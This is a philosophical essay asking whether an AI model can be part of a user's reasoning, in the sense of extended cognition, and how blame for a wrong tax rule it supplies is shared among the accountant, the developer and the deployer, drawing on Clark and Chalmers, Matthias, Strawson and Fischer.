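# Who is responsible when an AI model is part of the user's own reasoning

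## The question, and the ideas of mind and blame it rests on

Many people now reason with the help of AI models, asking for a rule, a plan or a recommendation and often adopting the model's reasoning along with its answer. Some philosophers hold that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking, a view called extended cognition. Their opponents defend embedded cognition, the view that outside things influence thinking, sometimes heavily, without being part of it. If extended cognition is right about AI models, a model's mistake may also be its user's mistake, which bears on who deserves blame when the mistake does harm.

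Suppose an accountant is working out what a client who has bought a delivery van may deduct from the year's taxable income. An AI model supplies the rule that the whole price is deductible in the year of purchase, but the law requires this client to spread the deduction over several years. The return is filed using the wrong rule, and the tax office fines the client.

The case has three versions. In version A, the accountant opens a chatbot, asks about the van once and copies the answer into the return. In version B, she has worked with the same model every day for two years. It stores information about all her clients' affairs, and she lets it reason through each return. She stopped checking its steps long ago, so she doesn't check the rule about the van either. In version C, she gives the job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or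 a tax program. She starts it in the evening, and by morning it has prepared and filed the return without her ever seeing the rule.

The accountant is the user in each version. The developer is the company that built the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to accountants in a product, though one company may be both.

### How a notebook could be part of a mind

The best-known argument for extended cognition comes from *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). They describe a person who has to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. She can rotate the shape in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Rotating the shape with the implant seems to be thinking just as much as rotating it in the imagination is. The button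 does the same computational work as the implant, so there seems to be no reason to treat it differently. Objecting that the button lies outside the skull is circular, because the dispute is about whether thinking can extend beyond the skull.

Players of the computer game Tetris can already choose whether to rotate a shape with a button or in their heads. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in the head. Players press the button to find out whether a shape fits as well as to put it in place, so they do some of their thinking by pressing it.

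In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls the general rule behind these examples the parity principle. Under this principle, when a part of the world works as a process that we would call cognitive without hesitation if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's cognitive process for that time.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as processes, can lie outside the head. They compare two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga hears of an exhibition there, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since most of a person's beliefs lie unused in memory most of the time. On this argument,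 stored information is a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what a person does. Otto's notebook entry plays that part for him, so he also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

A common reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads the entry. Clark answers that one could also say Inga first believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. After long habit, Otto uses his notebook as directly as Inga uses her memory. This answer depends on the habit, so it would not work for a tourist who opens a guidebook once. Clark and Chalmers accept that they would be much less likely to ascribe a standing belief in that case. Version A of the accountant's case resembles the tourist's,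 and version B is closer to Otto's.

The same argument covers errors. Twin Otto is just like Otto except that he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers describe him as believing that the museum is there. The mistake is on paper, but it is still his false belief. If a model can play the same role for the accountant as the notebook does for Otto, the wrong rule about the van was her false belief, even though it was stored on a company's servers. Unlike the accountant, however, Twin Otto wrote down the mistake himself.

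Not everything that a person consults becomes part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one, and these have become the usual tests, the coupling conditions:

- The resource is a constant in the person's life. Where the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- The information in it is directly available, without difficulty.
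- The person automatically endorses what he retrieves.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They call the condition of past endorsement "arguable", since people may also pick up beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory. They think the other conditions certainly matter. The conditions don't draw a sharp line between what counts as a belief and what doesn't. As a case meets fewer of them, the word "belief" fits it less well, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether it is a belief.

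In his later paper, Clark leaves past endorsement off the list of conditions and says more about automatic endorsement. The user should not normally scrutinise what the resource supplies, "unlike the opinions of other people", and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. A book in a home library does not qualify, and neither does Google on a phone, which in his view fails on endorsement. Other people usually fail too, though the 1998 paper allowed that a person's beliefs might in some cases be embodied in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator. On that view, the client with the van may have had some beliefs embodied in an accountant before any model was involved. Whether a language model can meet the conditions is disputed, and it has the best chance in version B.

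*AI as IA* (2025) describes an argument about moral advice: if an AI adviser has become an extension of its user's mind, the user reasons authentically whenever the device does. By the same logic, the accountant did the reasoning about the van, so she is responsible for the error. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, give a reason to be cautious about this inference. They study AI extenders, which are AI systems that perform a substantial part of their user's cognitive process and are not autonomous by themselves. One of their examples is a taxi driver who follows a navigation app without question and could barely find her way without it. Her agency depends on the app whether the app is part of her thinking or only influences it. They argue that whether the app is part of her as an agent is a separate question, which a theory of cognition alone does not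 answer, because it also depends on whether she is in control or, for instance, manipulated.

### What blame requires

Causing a harm is not enough for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that she is to blame.

Philosophers usually add two conditions, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition is that the person had enough freedom or control in what she did. (On one influential account, guidance control, she meets this condition if she acted from a process of her own that responds to reasons.) The knowledge condition is that she was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things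 that she might have to be aware of: the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. In its running example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill. The accountant is in much the same position, since she knows that she is filing a return but not that it contains an unlawful deduction.

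Ignorance does not always excuse a person, though. John may have thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a conspicuous sign above the button. Most philosophers think that if he is to blame for his ignorance, it does not excuse him, or at least not completely. For the same reason, many of them ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen as well as what she actually foresaw. So the accountant has to show both that she did not know the rule was wrong and that she could not have been expected to find out.

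Supporters of Version B disagree about whether the awareness must be a conscious thought at the time of acting. If it must, an accountant whose trust has become a habit has, in principle, an excuse, because the possibility of error never crosses her mind. Others find this too lenient. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, and if only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape blame by deliberately not thinking about the risks. On this second view, it may be enough that the accountant knows models get tax rules wrong, even if she isn't thinking about it at the time. The second view looks more plausible for professionals, since remembering to check is part of what their clients pay for.

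The accountant's control also differs between the versions. In A and B she can look up the rule before she files. In C she is asleep when the return is filed, so any control she had was in her decision the evening before to hand over the job.

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, divided the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He couldn't help it" concern a particular injury and leave the person's standing as a responsible adult untouched. Someone who pleads "He's only a child" is asking us to stop seeing him as a person of whom we can make the usual demands. Philosophers now follow Gary Watson in calling the first kind excuses and the second kind exemptions.

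If the accountant has a defence, it is an excuse. A model is instead exempt, at least according to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, even though we can judge their outputs by moral standards. Strawson wrote that we may come to see an exempt person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". He was writing about human beings, but the words also describe fairly well what a developer does with a faulty model. If the model is exempt, it cannot bear any of the blame, so whatever blame there is belongs to people and companies.

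The word "responsible" covers several things besides blame. A person is blameworthy if she deserves moral criticism for something she did or failed to do. She is answerable if others may ask her to explain herself, though some philosophers give "answerability" more technical meanings. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) begins by separating this sense from being open to resentment and censure. A person is liable if she has a legal duty to pay or be punished. The fined client is liable and may have done nothing wrong beyond choosing this accountant. The accountant owes the client an explanation even if she was as careful as anyone could ask, and a court might make her repay the fine without settling whether she deserves moral criticism. Sometimes nobody is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking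 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents, through taxes and insurance.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is more troubling than an accident of that kind because blame seems due, but nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The rule is fair because the operating manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives him control. Machines that learn don't fit this rule. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs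 a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias argues that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, so society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning of its dangers. This is a considerable concession, since the manufacturer did control the choice to sell it.

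### Three questions

The accountant's case raises three questions. Was the model's reasoning about the van part of her mind, or only an influence on it? What is she to blame for? And what are others, especially the developer and the deployer, to blame for?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Hardly anyone would count the chatbot in version A as part of the accountant's mind, yet she may well be to blame for filing on a rule she never checked. In version B, the model may be part of her mind, yet she may still be blameless, because people can hold false beliefs through no fault of their own. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else slipped into his notebook. If he would, it would be harsh to blame him for following it to the wrong street.

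We also cannot find the companies' share of responsibility by subtracting the accountant's. Klenk (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that when outcomes depend on what such systems contribute, it may become unclear how to attribute responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Nobody seemed to qualify for blame in the elevator case, but there are several candidates in the van case, and finding the accountant responsible would not clear the company that sold her the product.

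## When a model counts as part of someone's reasoning

The wrong rule about the van can count as the accountant's own false belief only if her use of the model meets the coupling conditions, at least roughly. Clark and Chalmers drew these conditions from the case of a notebook, whose entries stay the same between readings. But a language model generates each answer afresh, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

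This makes it harder to say that the accountant already had a belief about vans. A standing belief has to exist before the person looks it up. If the model would have given the wrong rule whenever and however she asked, the rule resembles an entry in Otto's notebook. If it would have given the right rule the day before, it is unclear what she believed that day. Saying that the model carried out part of her reasoning avoids this problem, because a process doesn't have to exist before it runs. Pressing the button in Tetris does part of the player's thinking, even though the button stores no answer.

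### Three ways of using a model

The accountant may open a chatbot now and then, as in version A. She may work every day with an assistant that has a long-term memory of her clients, as in version B. Or her tax program may have a built-in model that proposes an entry for each field as she reaches it, and she can accept the entry with one key. She then sees every entry before the return goes out, unlike in version C.

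A chatbot that someone uses only occasionally fails the condition of constancy. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a personal organiser's contents count less clearly as its owner's beliefs if she often acts without looking at it, or answers relevant questions with "I don't know". A similar test for the accountant is what she does when a client phones to ask about a van. In version A she might answer from memory, admit that she doesn't know, or try the chatbot. In version B she routinely turns to the assistant. The built-in model is available for every return, but not when the client catches her away from her desk. Occasional gaps like this don't disqualify it, just as Otto's notebook still counts even though he showers without it. The information only has to be easily available in most of the situations where it matters.

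A resource can also count as part of someone's reasoning on only one subject. In an example from the 1998 paper, a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe chatbots as multifunctional cognitive artifacts in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, so it makes sense to ask, for each task, whether the chatbot is part of the user's reasoning. The assistant could be part of the accountant's thinking about tax and remain an outside source on everything else.

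Updates raise a problem that Otto didn't have with his notebook. A developer can replace the model behind the assistant overnight, and the accountant may keep consulting the assistant as before while its answers change. She still meets Clark and Chalmers's condition as worded, because the condition concerns how regularly she consults the resource. But they counted the notebook partly because its information is reliably there when Otto needs it, and an update can take away information the accountant relies on.

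The condition of easy access is less demanding. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and they still credit her with beliefs. They would hesitate if she had to struggle for the information and got mixed results. An occasional chatbot user can be in that position, since she has to explain the client's business from the beginning and may word the question badly. She needs only a few words to consult the assistant with a memory, and none to consult the built-in model.

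Automatic endorsement depends on the user as well as the product. According to the 1998 paper, the Internet would probably fail several of the criteria unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. The accountant in version A is trusting enough, since she copies the answer without checking it, but she uses the chatbot too rarely for it to be part of her mind. In version B, her trust has become a habit. With the built-in model, she may accept most entries by reflex and pause over a few.

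None of the three meets the condition of past endorsement for the van, because she had never seen the rule before. The assistant comes closer to meeting it for facts about her clients, many of which are in its memory because she typed them in, though it may also have saved conclusions she never read. If past endorsement were essential, a model could store her beliefs but could not supply new ones. Clark and Chalmers doubt that it is essential. The condition also makes little sense for processes, since nobody endorses the result of a mental rotation before carrying it out.

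A chatbot used only occasionally therefore doesn't count as part of the accountant's reasoning. The assistant and the built-in model are constant and accessible enough, so whether they count depends mainly on how the accountant treats what they supply.

### The endorsement problem

Suppose two accountants use the same assistant equally often. One checks every rule against the tax code before she files, and the other checks nothing. Only the second accountant meets the condition of automatic endorsement, and so has the better claim to an extended mind.

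Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) observe in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but people should not automatically accept a language model's output. They add that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly through uncritical acceptance. They conclude that a well-used model fails the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended".

The result is less absurd than it looks, because having an extended mind doesn't mean reasoning well. A person who trusts every hazy memory has many false beliefs that are still her own. Likewise, a defender of the theory can say that the careless accountant believed the wrong rule without approving of how she came to believe it. The problem is more serious for people who recommend AI models as extensions of the mind, because under the classical conditions, they would be recommending that people stop checking the models.

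One reply is that good checking can itself be habitual. People rely on memory by default but hesitate when something seems off. An accountant could treat her AI assistant the same way, accepting routine figures without thought but stopping when the deduction for a vehicle looks too large. She would still meet Clark's version of the condition, which requires only that the user not normally scrutinise what the resource supplies. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. On that view, the remedy for careless trust is to teach people to trust more carefully, since they will go on building tools into their thinking anyway.

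This reply works only if the accountant has doubts when the assistant is likely to be wrong. A faulty memory often feels vague, which is a reason to check it. A model's errors come with less warning. Margondai and colleagues cite findings that models' stated confidence tends to be high whether or not their answers are right. The accountant therefore has to use her own knowledge of tax to spot errors, and after years of relying on the assistant she may have less of that knowledge than she used to.

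Another response is to drop the condition of automatic endorsement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, require the resource to be constant in the person's life, highly accessible and reliable. Reliability is a property of the tool, so a tool can still meet these conditions when a careful user checks its output. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, also move away from the classical conditions, but for a different reason. They study homes and classrooms where networked devices learn about the user in the background, without an explicit interface. They find the conditions of trust and ready availability ill-suited to describing such systems, which the user does not deliberately engage with.

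*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes further than most work in treating AI as a working part of a person's cognition, but it argues that the person and the system should constrain each other. The person keeps control of goals and value judgements, and the system should have to justify its claims and signal uncertainty. On this account, a user who never questions the system has integrated it badly.

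The condition of automatic endorsement separated Otto's notebook from other people's opinions. Without it, an accountant who regularly telephones a knowledgeable colleague and checks what he tells her begins to look like an extended thinker too. Another condition has to exclude the colleague from her reasoning, and the usual candidate is how closely the two work together.

Much of the paradox disappears if we distinguish beliefs from processes. Clark and Chalmers introduced automatic endorsement as a test for beliefs, and their Tetris example did not rely on it. The careless accountant has a stronger case that the rule in the assistant was already her belief. But a careful accountant who questions the model's steps, corrects them and asks again may have a stronger case that its work was part of her reasoning. A careful user who instead takes a finished answer and verifies it separately is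 treating the model much like a reference book.

### Part of the mind, or an influence on it

Some critics think that no degree of coupling could be enough to make a model part of someone's reasoning. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that defenders of extended cognition confuse causal coupling with constitution when they infer that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with that thinking. A plant depends on the sun without the sun being part of the plant. Two years of daily use show that the assistant strongly affects how the accountant thinks, but on this objection, ten more years would still not show that it is part of the accountant's thinking.

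"The Extended Mind" (1998) notes that removing the external component makes the whole system perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. Critics can object that a plant also does worse without the sun, yet the sun is not part of the plant. A drop in performance therefore cannot be enough to make something part of a system.

Defenders can reply that their case rests on what the resource does once the person is coupled to it. Looking up an address would be remembering if it happened inside the head, whereas what happens in the sun would not be growth even if it happened inside the plant. Clark and Chalmers therefore ask their opponents to name an important difference between Otto and Inga other than location.

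Adams and Aizawa object that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. Clark has answered that some of what goes on in the head also depends on convention, as when a person reasons about sets by imagining overlapping circles. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, accept that generative models have only the second kind of meaning. They compare a model to road signs, which direct traffic without understanding anything, and imagine an AI system that produces new layouts of signs from traffic data. The results can look purposeful even though the system has no purposes. They still think that its contributions can be part of a person's intentional activity. Adams and Aizawa's objection succeeds only if each part of a thinking process must have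 meaning of its own, rather than just the process as a whole, and this remains in dispute.

Robert Rupert, a leading defender of embedded cognition, argues more modestly that the embedded view explains the same behaviour while requiring fewer changes to psychology. Human memory has features that a notebook lacks. For instance, people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. A science that put memories and notebook entries in one category could make fewer true generalisations about that category.

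Clark and Chalmers consider such differences striking but superficial. They think a wider concept of belief would be more useful because it would group together everything that guides action in the same way.

"The Extended Mind" argues that mentioning Otto's notebook only complicates an explanation of what he does. This argument is weaker for a language model. An explanation can leave out the notebook because the notebook works predictably. But if an accountant treats vans one way in March and another way in April because the developer has updated her model, an explanation that leaves out the model misses the cause. This doesn't refute extended cognition, because explanations sometimes mention the brain for the same reason, as when someone forgets an address because she is drunk. But Rupert's case is stronger against an assistant that changes than against the notebook.

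### Tools that do what brains cannot

Rupert assumes in his comparison that an outside resource should work like the inner one it replaces. The parity principle encourages that assumption, which fits a notebook that stands in for a failing memory but fits AI less well. As Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out, an argument from similarity fails when a tool gives people an ability that no brain could provide alone.

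A later group of theorists, the "second wave", therefore gave up the search for similarity. On their view, a tool can be part of thinking because it complements the brain by doing what the brain does badly or not at all. Clark had already written, in a passage that *Enacting Media* quotes, that external structures "complement our individual cognitive profiles". For example, when someone multiplies long numbers on paper, the paper keeps the intermediate results in view, which the brain does poorly, while the person does the small sums. Paper holds figures differently from memory, but this is no objection to the view, because that difference is why the person uses paper.

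Second-wave theorists tend to treat integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo summarise Richard Heersmink's list, which includes how reliable and durable the resource is, how much the person trusts it, how information flows between them, how well it suits that person, and how much using it has changed them. In version B, the accountant's use of the assistant scores high on most of these. The assistant has details about her clients, information passes both ways, and she has reorganised her work around it. Occasional use of a chatbot scores low on nearly all of them.

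The complementary view answers Rupert's point about differences, but it makes the boundary harder to draw. Almost every useful tool does something the brain cannot, so if complementing the brain were enough, a bus timetable would be part of the traveller's mind.

### An extended person or a pair

Hernández-Orallo and Vold try to draw the boundary by looking at how the person and the system work together. They define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to enable or improve cognition, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. AI extenders are one kind of cognitive extender. Removing an extender may even leave the person worse off than before she had it, if her own skill has faded. Lessons are not extenders under this definition, since a person who has learned a method from a machine keeps the benefit when the machine is gone.

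A[E] stands for a person, A, whose abilities are extended by a system, E, called an extender. A[E] is still one individual. A+E stands for a person and a system working as a pair, where the focus is on what they achieve together. Telakivi and colleagues adopt this distinction and conclude that what A[E] does is neither collaboration nor shared agency, because the extender is not autonomous.

Translation shows the difference between outsourcing a task to a machine and being extended by it. Someone who gives a machine a whole novel and takes back the finished text has outsourced the job, however good the translation is. Another user might work with a translation system regularly and interactively, giving it the easy passages, keeping those she expects it to get wrong, and correcting sentences that make no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, the result can be much better than she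 or the system could manage alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this as extension because she controls the system and integrates its work into her own.

Their example reverses the endorsement problem. A translator who notices mistakes and overrules the system is extended, while one who accepts a finished text unread has merely outsourced the translation. Likewise, if the accountant and the assistant work through a return together, version B can be a case of A[E]. If she only passes it a client's papers every day and files whatever comes back, she is outsourcing, no matter how long the habit has lasted. Version B as first described, in which she stopped checking the steps long ago, is uncomfortably close to outsourcing, even though it does well on the classical conditions.

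The requirement that the extender lack autonomy is harder to apply to recent systems. An assistant may decide which documents to search and which rule is relevant, and an AI agent that files returns overnight does far more. Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the distinction is not always clear. They mention that parents can extend their children's cognition and very close couples can extend each other's, though all these people are autonomous. So extension in general does not strictly require a lack of autonomy, though it remains part of what they mean by an AI extender.

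### Which system is at the centre

If a person and a model form one system, something has to make it the person's system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports Clark's answer that thinking can extend beyond the organism while the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element". This is obvious with a notebook, but an active model raises the question of whether the model could be the thinker and the things around it its notebook.

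In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine that possibility with a system they call Digital Andy. They split 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, into short passages and stored them in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to a GPT model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, adds text to the model's input without changing the model itself.

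The model answered "Who is Otto?" by describing the Germanic origins of the name when it had no passages and only a standard instruction to be helpful. With the passages, it identified Otto as the man with the notebook. The database therefore seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto.

One problem with the comparison is that some of the information was already in the model. When the researchers told it to impersonate Clark but gave it no passages, it could still identify Otto. They conclude that this overlap does no harm. If Inga remembered the address but chose to rely on a notebook, her use of the notebook could still be extended cognition, provided that she acted on what she read there. By the same reasoning, what matters is whether the accountant used the model's answer, regardless of whether she could have worked out the rule about the van herself.

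The other, more damaging difference is that Otto opens his notebook himself, while Digital Andy does not start its own searches. The app receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and delivers the reply. One could as easily say that the model is part of the app's extended processing. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that they do not all agree on how much the point matters. They add that this objection would not apply to newer systems in which the model judges when its own knowledge falls short and retrieves documents itself.

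Their test can also be applied to the user. An accountant who asks her assistant a question starts the process and acts on the result, so she is at its centre, as Otto is. The built-in model makes its proposals unasked, but that need not disqualify it, since Smart and colleagues allow that Otto's mind might still extend to a helper who watched him and anticipated what he needed to know. This is in tension with the idea of an AI extender, though, because the more a model decides for itself what to look up, the stronger the case for treating it as an extended system in its own right rather than as a non-autonomous part of someone else.

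### When the model helps to form the intention

Philosophers often call a tool transparent when its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task, as a blind man attends to the ground and not to his cane. Transparency seemed to be a sign that the tool had become part of the person, but Michael Wheeler, among others, has questioned whether this holds for smart devices. A user may not notice a device that anticipates her precisely because it makes choices she cannot see.

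Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate the worry with a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She may feel completely absorbed in playing while the racket predicts her intentions and intervenes in the stroke on a scale she isn't fully aware of. With a cane, a smooth feel is good evidence that the user is in control, because the cane responds only to her, but the racket can feel just as smooth when the player is not in control.

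In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) discusses several critics who think theories of extended cognition view technology too favorably. One of them, Haraldsen, argues that many digital systems advance the interests of companies, which may conflict with those of their users. Noller still maintains that language models can help constitute human thinking. These positions are compatible, since a tool can be part of someone's mind without serving her well. But if both are right, an accountant's own reasoning could include a tool that serves someone else's commercial interests, and she would be least likely to notice this when the tool ran smoothly.

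Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that such devices show the standard picture of extension, in which intentions start with the person and her tools help carry them out, to be incomplete. They propose the term "midtended cognition" for cases where a system helps to form the intention itself. In their opening example, a speaker at a conference is trying to describe the prose of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", which the speaker accepts to finish his sentence. The word expresses an opinion he already held but had not managed to put into words. A model that suggests the next word or line can do what the colleague did.

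Midtention, as they define it, occurs when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The person has to adopt what the system supplies as part of what she is doing, not just work alongside it.

Two scales describe how closely a person and an AI system are joined. Depth measures how finely their contributions interlock. At the shallow end, they exchange finished products, then sentences or paragraphs. Deeper down, they share single words and even letters, and at the deepest level the system would connect directly to the brain. Width measures how much of the person's context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written. Midtention is in the middle of the depth scale, deeper than exchanging complete units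 but shallower than a direct connection to the body or brain. Jazz musicians improvising together reach the same depth without any AI.

This classification separates cases that the coupling conditions treat alike. Most exchanges with a chatbot count as conversation, because the user sends a complete request and gets a complete reply. This is true even of a daily assistant with a long memory, which adds width but not depth. So version B, the best candidate on the classical conditions, is usually not midtended. The built-in model is a stronger candidate if it completes the accountant's entries while she is still writing them.

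In the central cases, people adopt a model's suggestion because it is what they were about to write, or would have written if they were thinking more clearly. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say people also adopt suggestions out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. An accountant might start typing a note about a van and accept the model's ending, which says the whole price is deductible this year. She may feel that she wrote the sentence herself, even if she would have rejected it after a moment's thought.

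## Whether being part of the user's mind makes the output the user's fault

Suppose that the assistant in version B really is part of the accountant's reasoning about tax. A short argument then seems to make the wrong rule about the van her fault:

1. The model is part of the accountant's reasoning.
2. She is responsible for what her reasoning produces.
3. Therefore, she is responsible for the model's errors.

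*The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) presents a version of what we can call the ownership argument. Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies so closely on an AI system to assess job candidates that the system meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If it is only a tool, attention falls on the developer, whose opaque software influenced Janet's decisions. But if it is part of her mind, her own mind produced the biased decisions, and we usually hold people responsible for the decisions their minds produce.

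The same reasoning gives people credit for good results. In another of their examples, an architect called Anna works out her designs with drafting software, and hardly anyone would credit her buildings to the software's creator. But part of their explanation is that Anna controls how information flows between herself and the program. Because of that control, she would deserve credit even if the program were only a tool, just as a violinist deserves credit for a performance on someone else's violin. So Anna's case supports the ownership argument less than it first seems to.

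### Parts of the brain that nobody controls

Brains malfunction too, so we can test the premise that people are responsible for what their reasoning produces without involving technology. Suppose an accountant has a brain tumour that makes her misjudge large sums, but she has no other symptoms and no reason to see a doctor. The misjudgements come from her own brain, but few people would blame her for them. People might well blame her if a doctor had told her about the tumour a month earlier and she had kept preparing returns.

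Compulsions raise the same problem. A man who cannot leave home without checking the lock forty times misses an appointment, and the thoughts that kept him at the door were entirely his own. Tomczyk (2023) makes a similar point about addiction in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*. She argues that even if an addict reasons before taking the drug, we cannot attribute the conclusion to his agency, because forces outside his control govern the reasoning. Some philosophers would excuse the addict only in part, but even a partial excuse is a problem for the premise, since the reasoning is entirely in his head.

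A sudden false memory is closer to the accountant's situation. Suppose she vividly remembers reading in the tax code that the client can deduct the whole price of the van at once, but she never read that. The memory feels like any other. If she had no reason to doubt it, she has the ordinary excuse that she didn't know. That excuse is weaker if the sum was large and the code was open on her desk. We would judge her differently in the two cases, but the memory is part of her mind in both, so being part of her mind can't explain the difference.

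A defender of the ownership argument could limit the premise to reasoning that works normally. But the tumour and the false memory excuse her because she couldn't control the process or notice that it had gone wrong. If "normally" means that she could, then whether she is to blame depends on control and knowledge rather than on what belongs to her mind. A defender could also weaken the conclusion, claiming only that she is answerable for the error, not that she is to blame for it. That is plausible, but she is just as answerable in version A, where the chatbot is not part of her mind.

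Extension is therefore not sufficient for blame. It is also not necessary, because the accountant may be to blame in version A, where the chatbot is only an outside source. Likewise, Janet would be to blame on the embedded view if she had noticed that the system was rejecting nearly every woman and kept using it. Charles Rathkopf takes a similar approach to brain-computer interfaces, which turn a person's brain activity into commands for a machine. As Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich report in *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), he thinks we should judge culpability for actions performed through one as we would for actions performed with any other complex tool.

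### Guidance control

If belonging to a person's mind doesn't make a process her responsibility, something else about her relation to it must. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have a detailed theory of what makes her responsible. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) first distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if she could have chosen and done something else. She has guidance control if she guides what she actually does, even if she had no alternative. Suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She could not have gone left, but she still steered the car. On Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control.

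A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. We test whether it is responsive to reasons by asking what she would do in other circumstances if she used the same mechanism. She must recognise reasons in a fairly orderly way, but she can be less consistent in acting on them. This allows for weakness of will, as when someone sees why she should check a figure but doesn't bother.

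For Fischer, a person makes a mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means coming to believe certain things about herself. Children usually acquire these beliefs as they grow up. They learn that their choices and movements affect the world, and that other people may fairly praise or resent them for it. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the person base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. Fischer calls the account subjective because it depends on how the person sees herself, and historical because it depends on how she came to be that way. The account does not require the mechanism to be inside her head.

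The account covers only the control condition for blame, so someone who has guidance control may still have the excuse of ignorance.

In version A, the mechanism is the accountant's professional judgement, which includes her decisions to consult a chatbot and copy its answer. She took responsibility for that judgement long ago. It also responds to reasons, since she would presumably not have copied the answer if it had told her to deduct the van twice, or if a colleague had warned her about the chatbot's tax advice. So she had guidance control. Her ignorance of the rule is a poor excuse, because she could easily have looked it up.

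Version B is harder because we can describe the mechanism in two ways. It could be the accountant and the assistant working together. That process may respond well to reasons, because the return would probably come out differently if the client's business were different. She also appears to have made the process her own, since she charges for the returns and expects clients to complain to her about mistakes. Or the mechanism could be her habit of accepting whatever the assistant supplies. That habit is much less responsive to reasons, because she would have accepted the wrong rule as readily as the right one, though a letter from the tax office might weaken it. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general formula for picking out the mechanism, so their theory leaves some room for dispute about her control.

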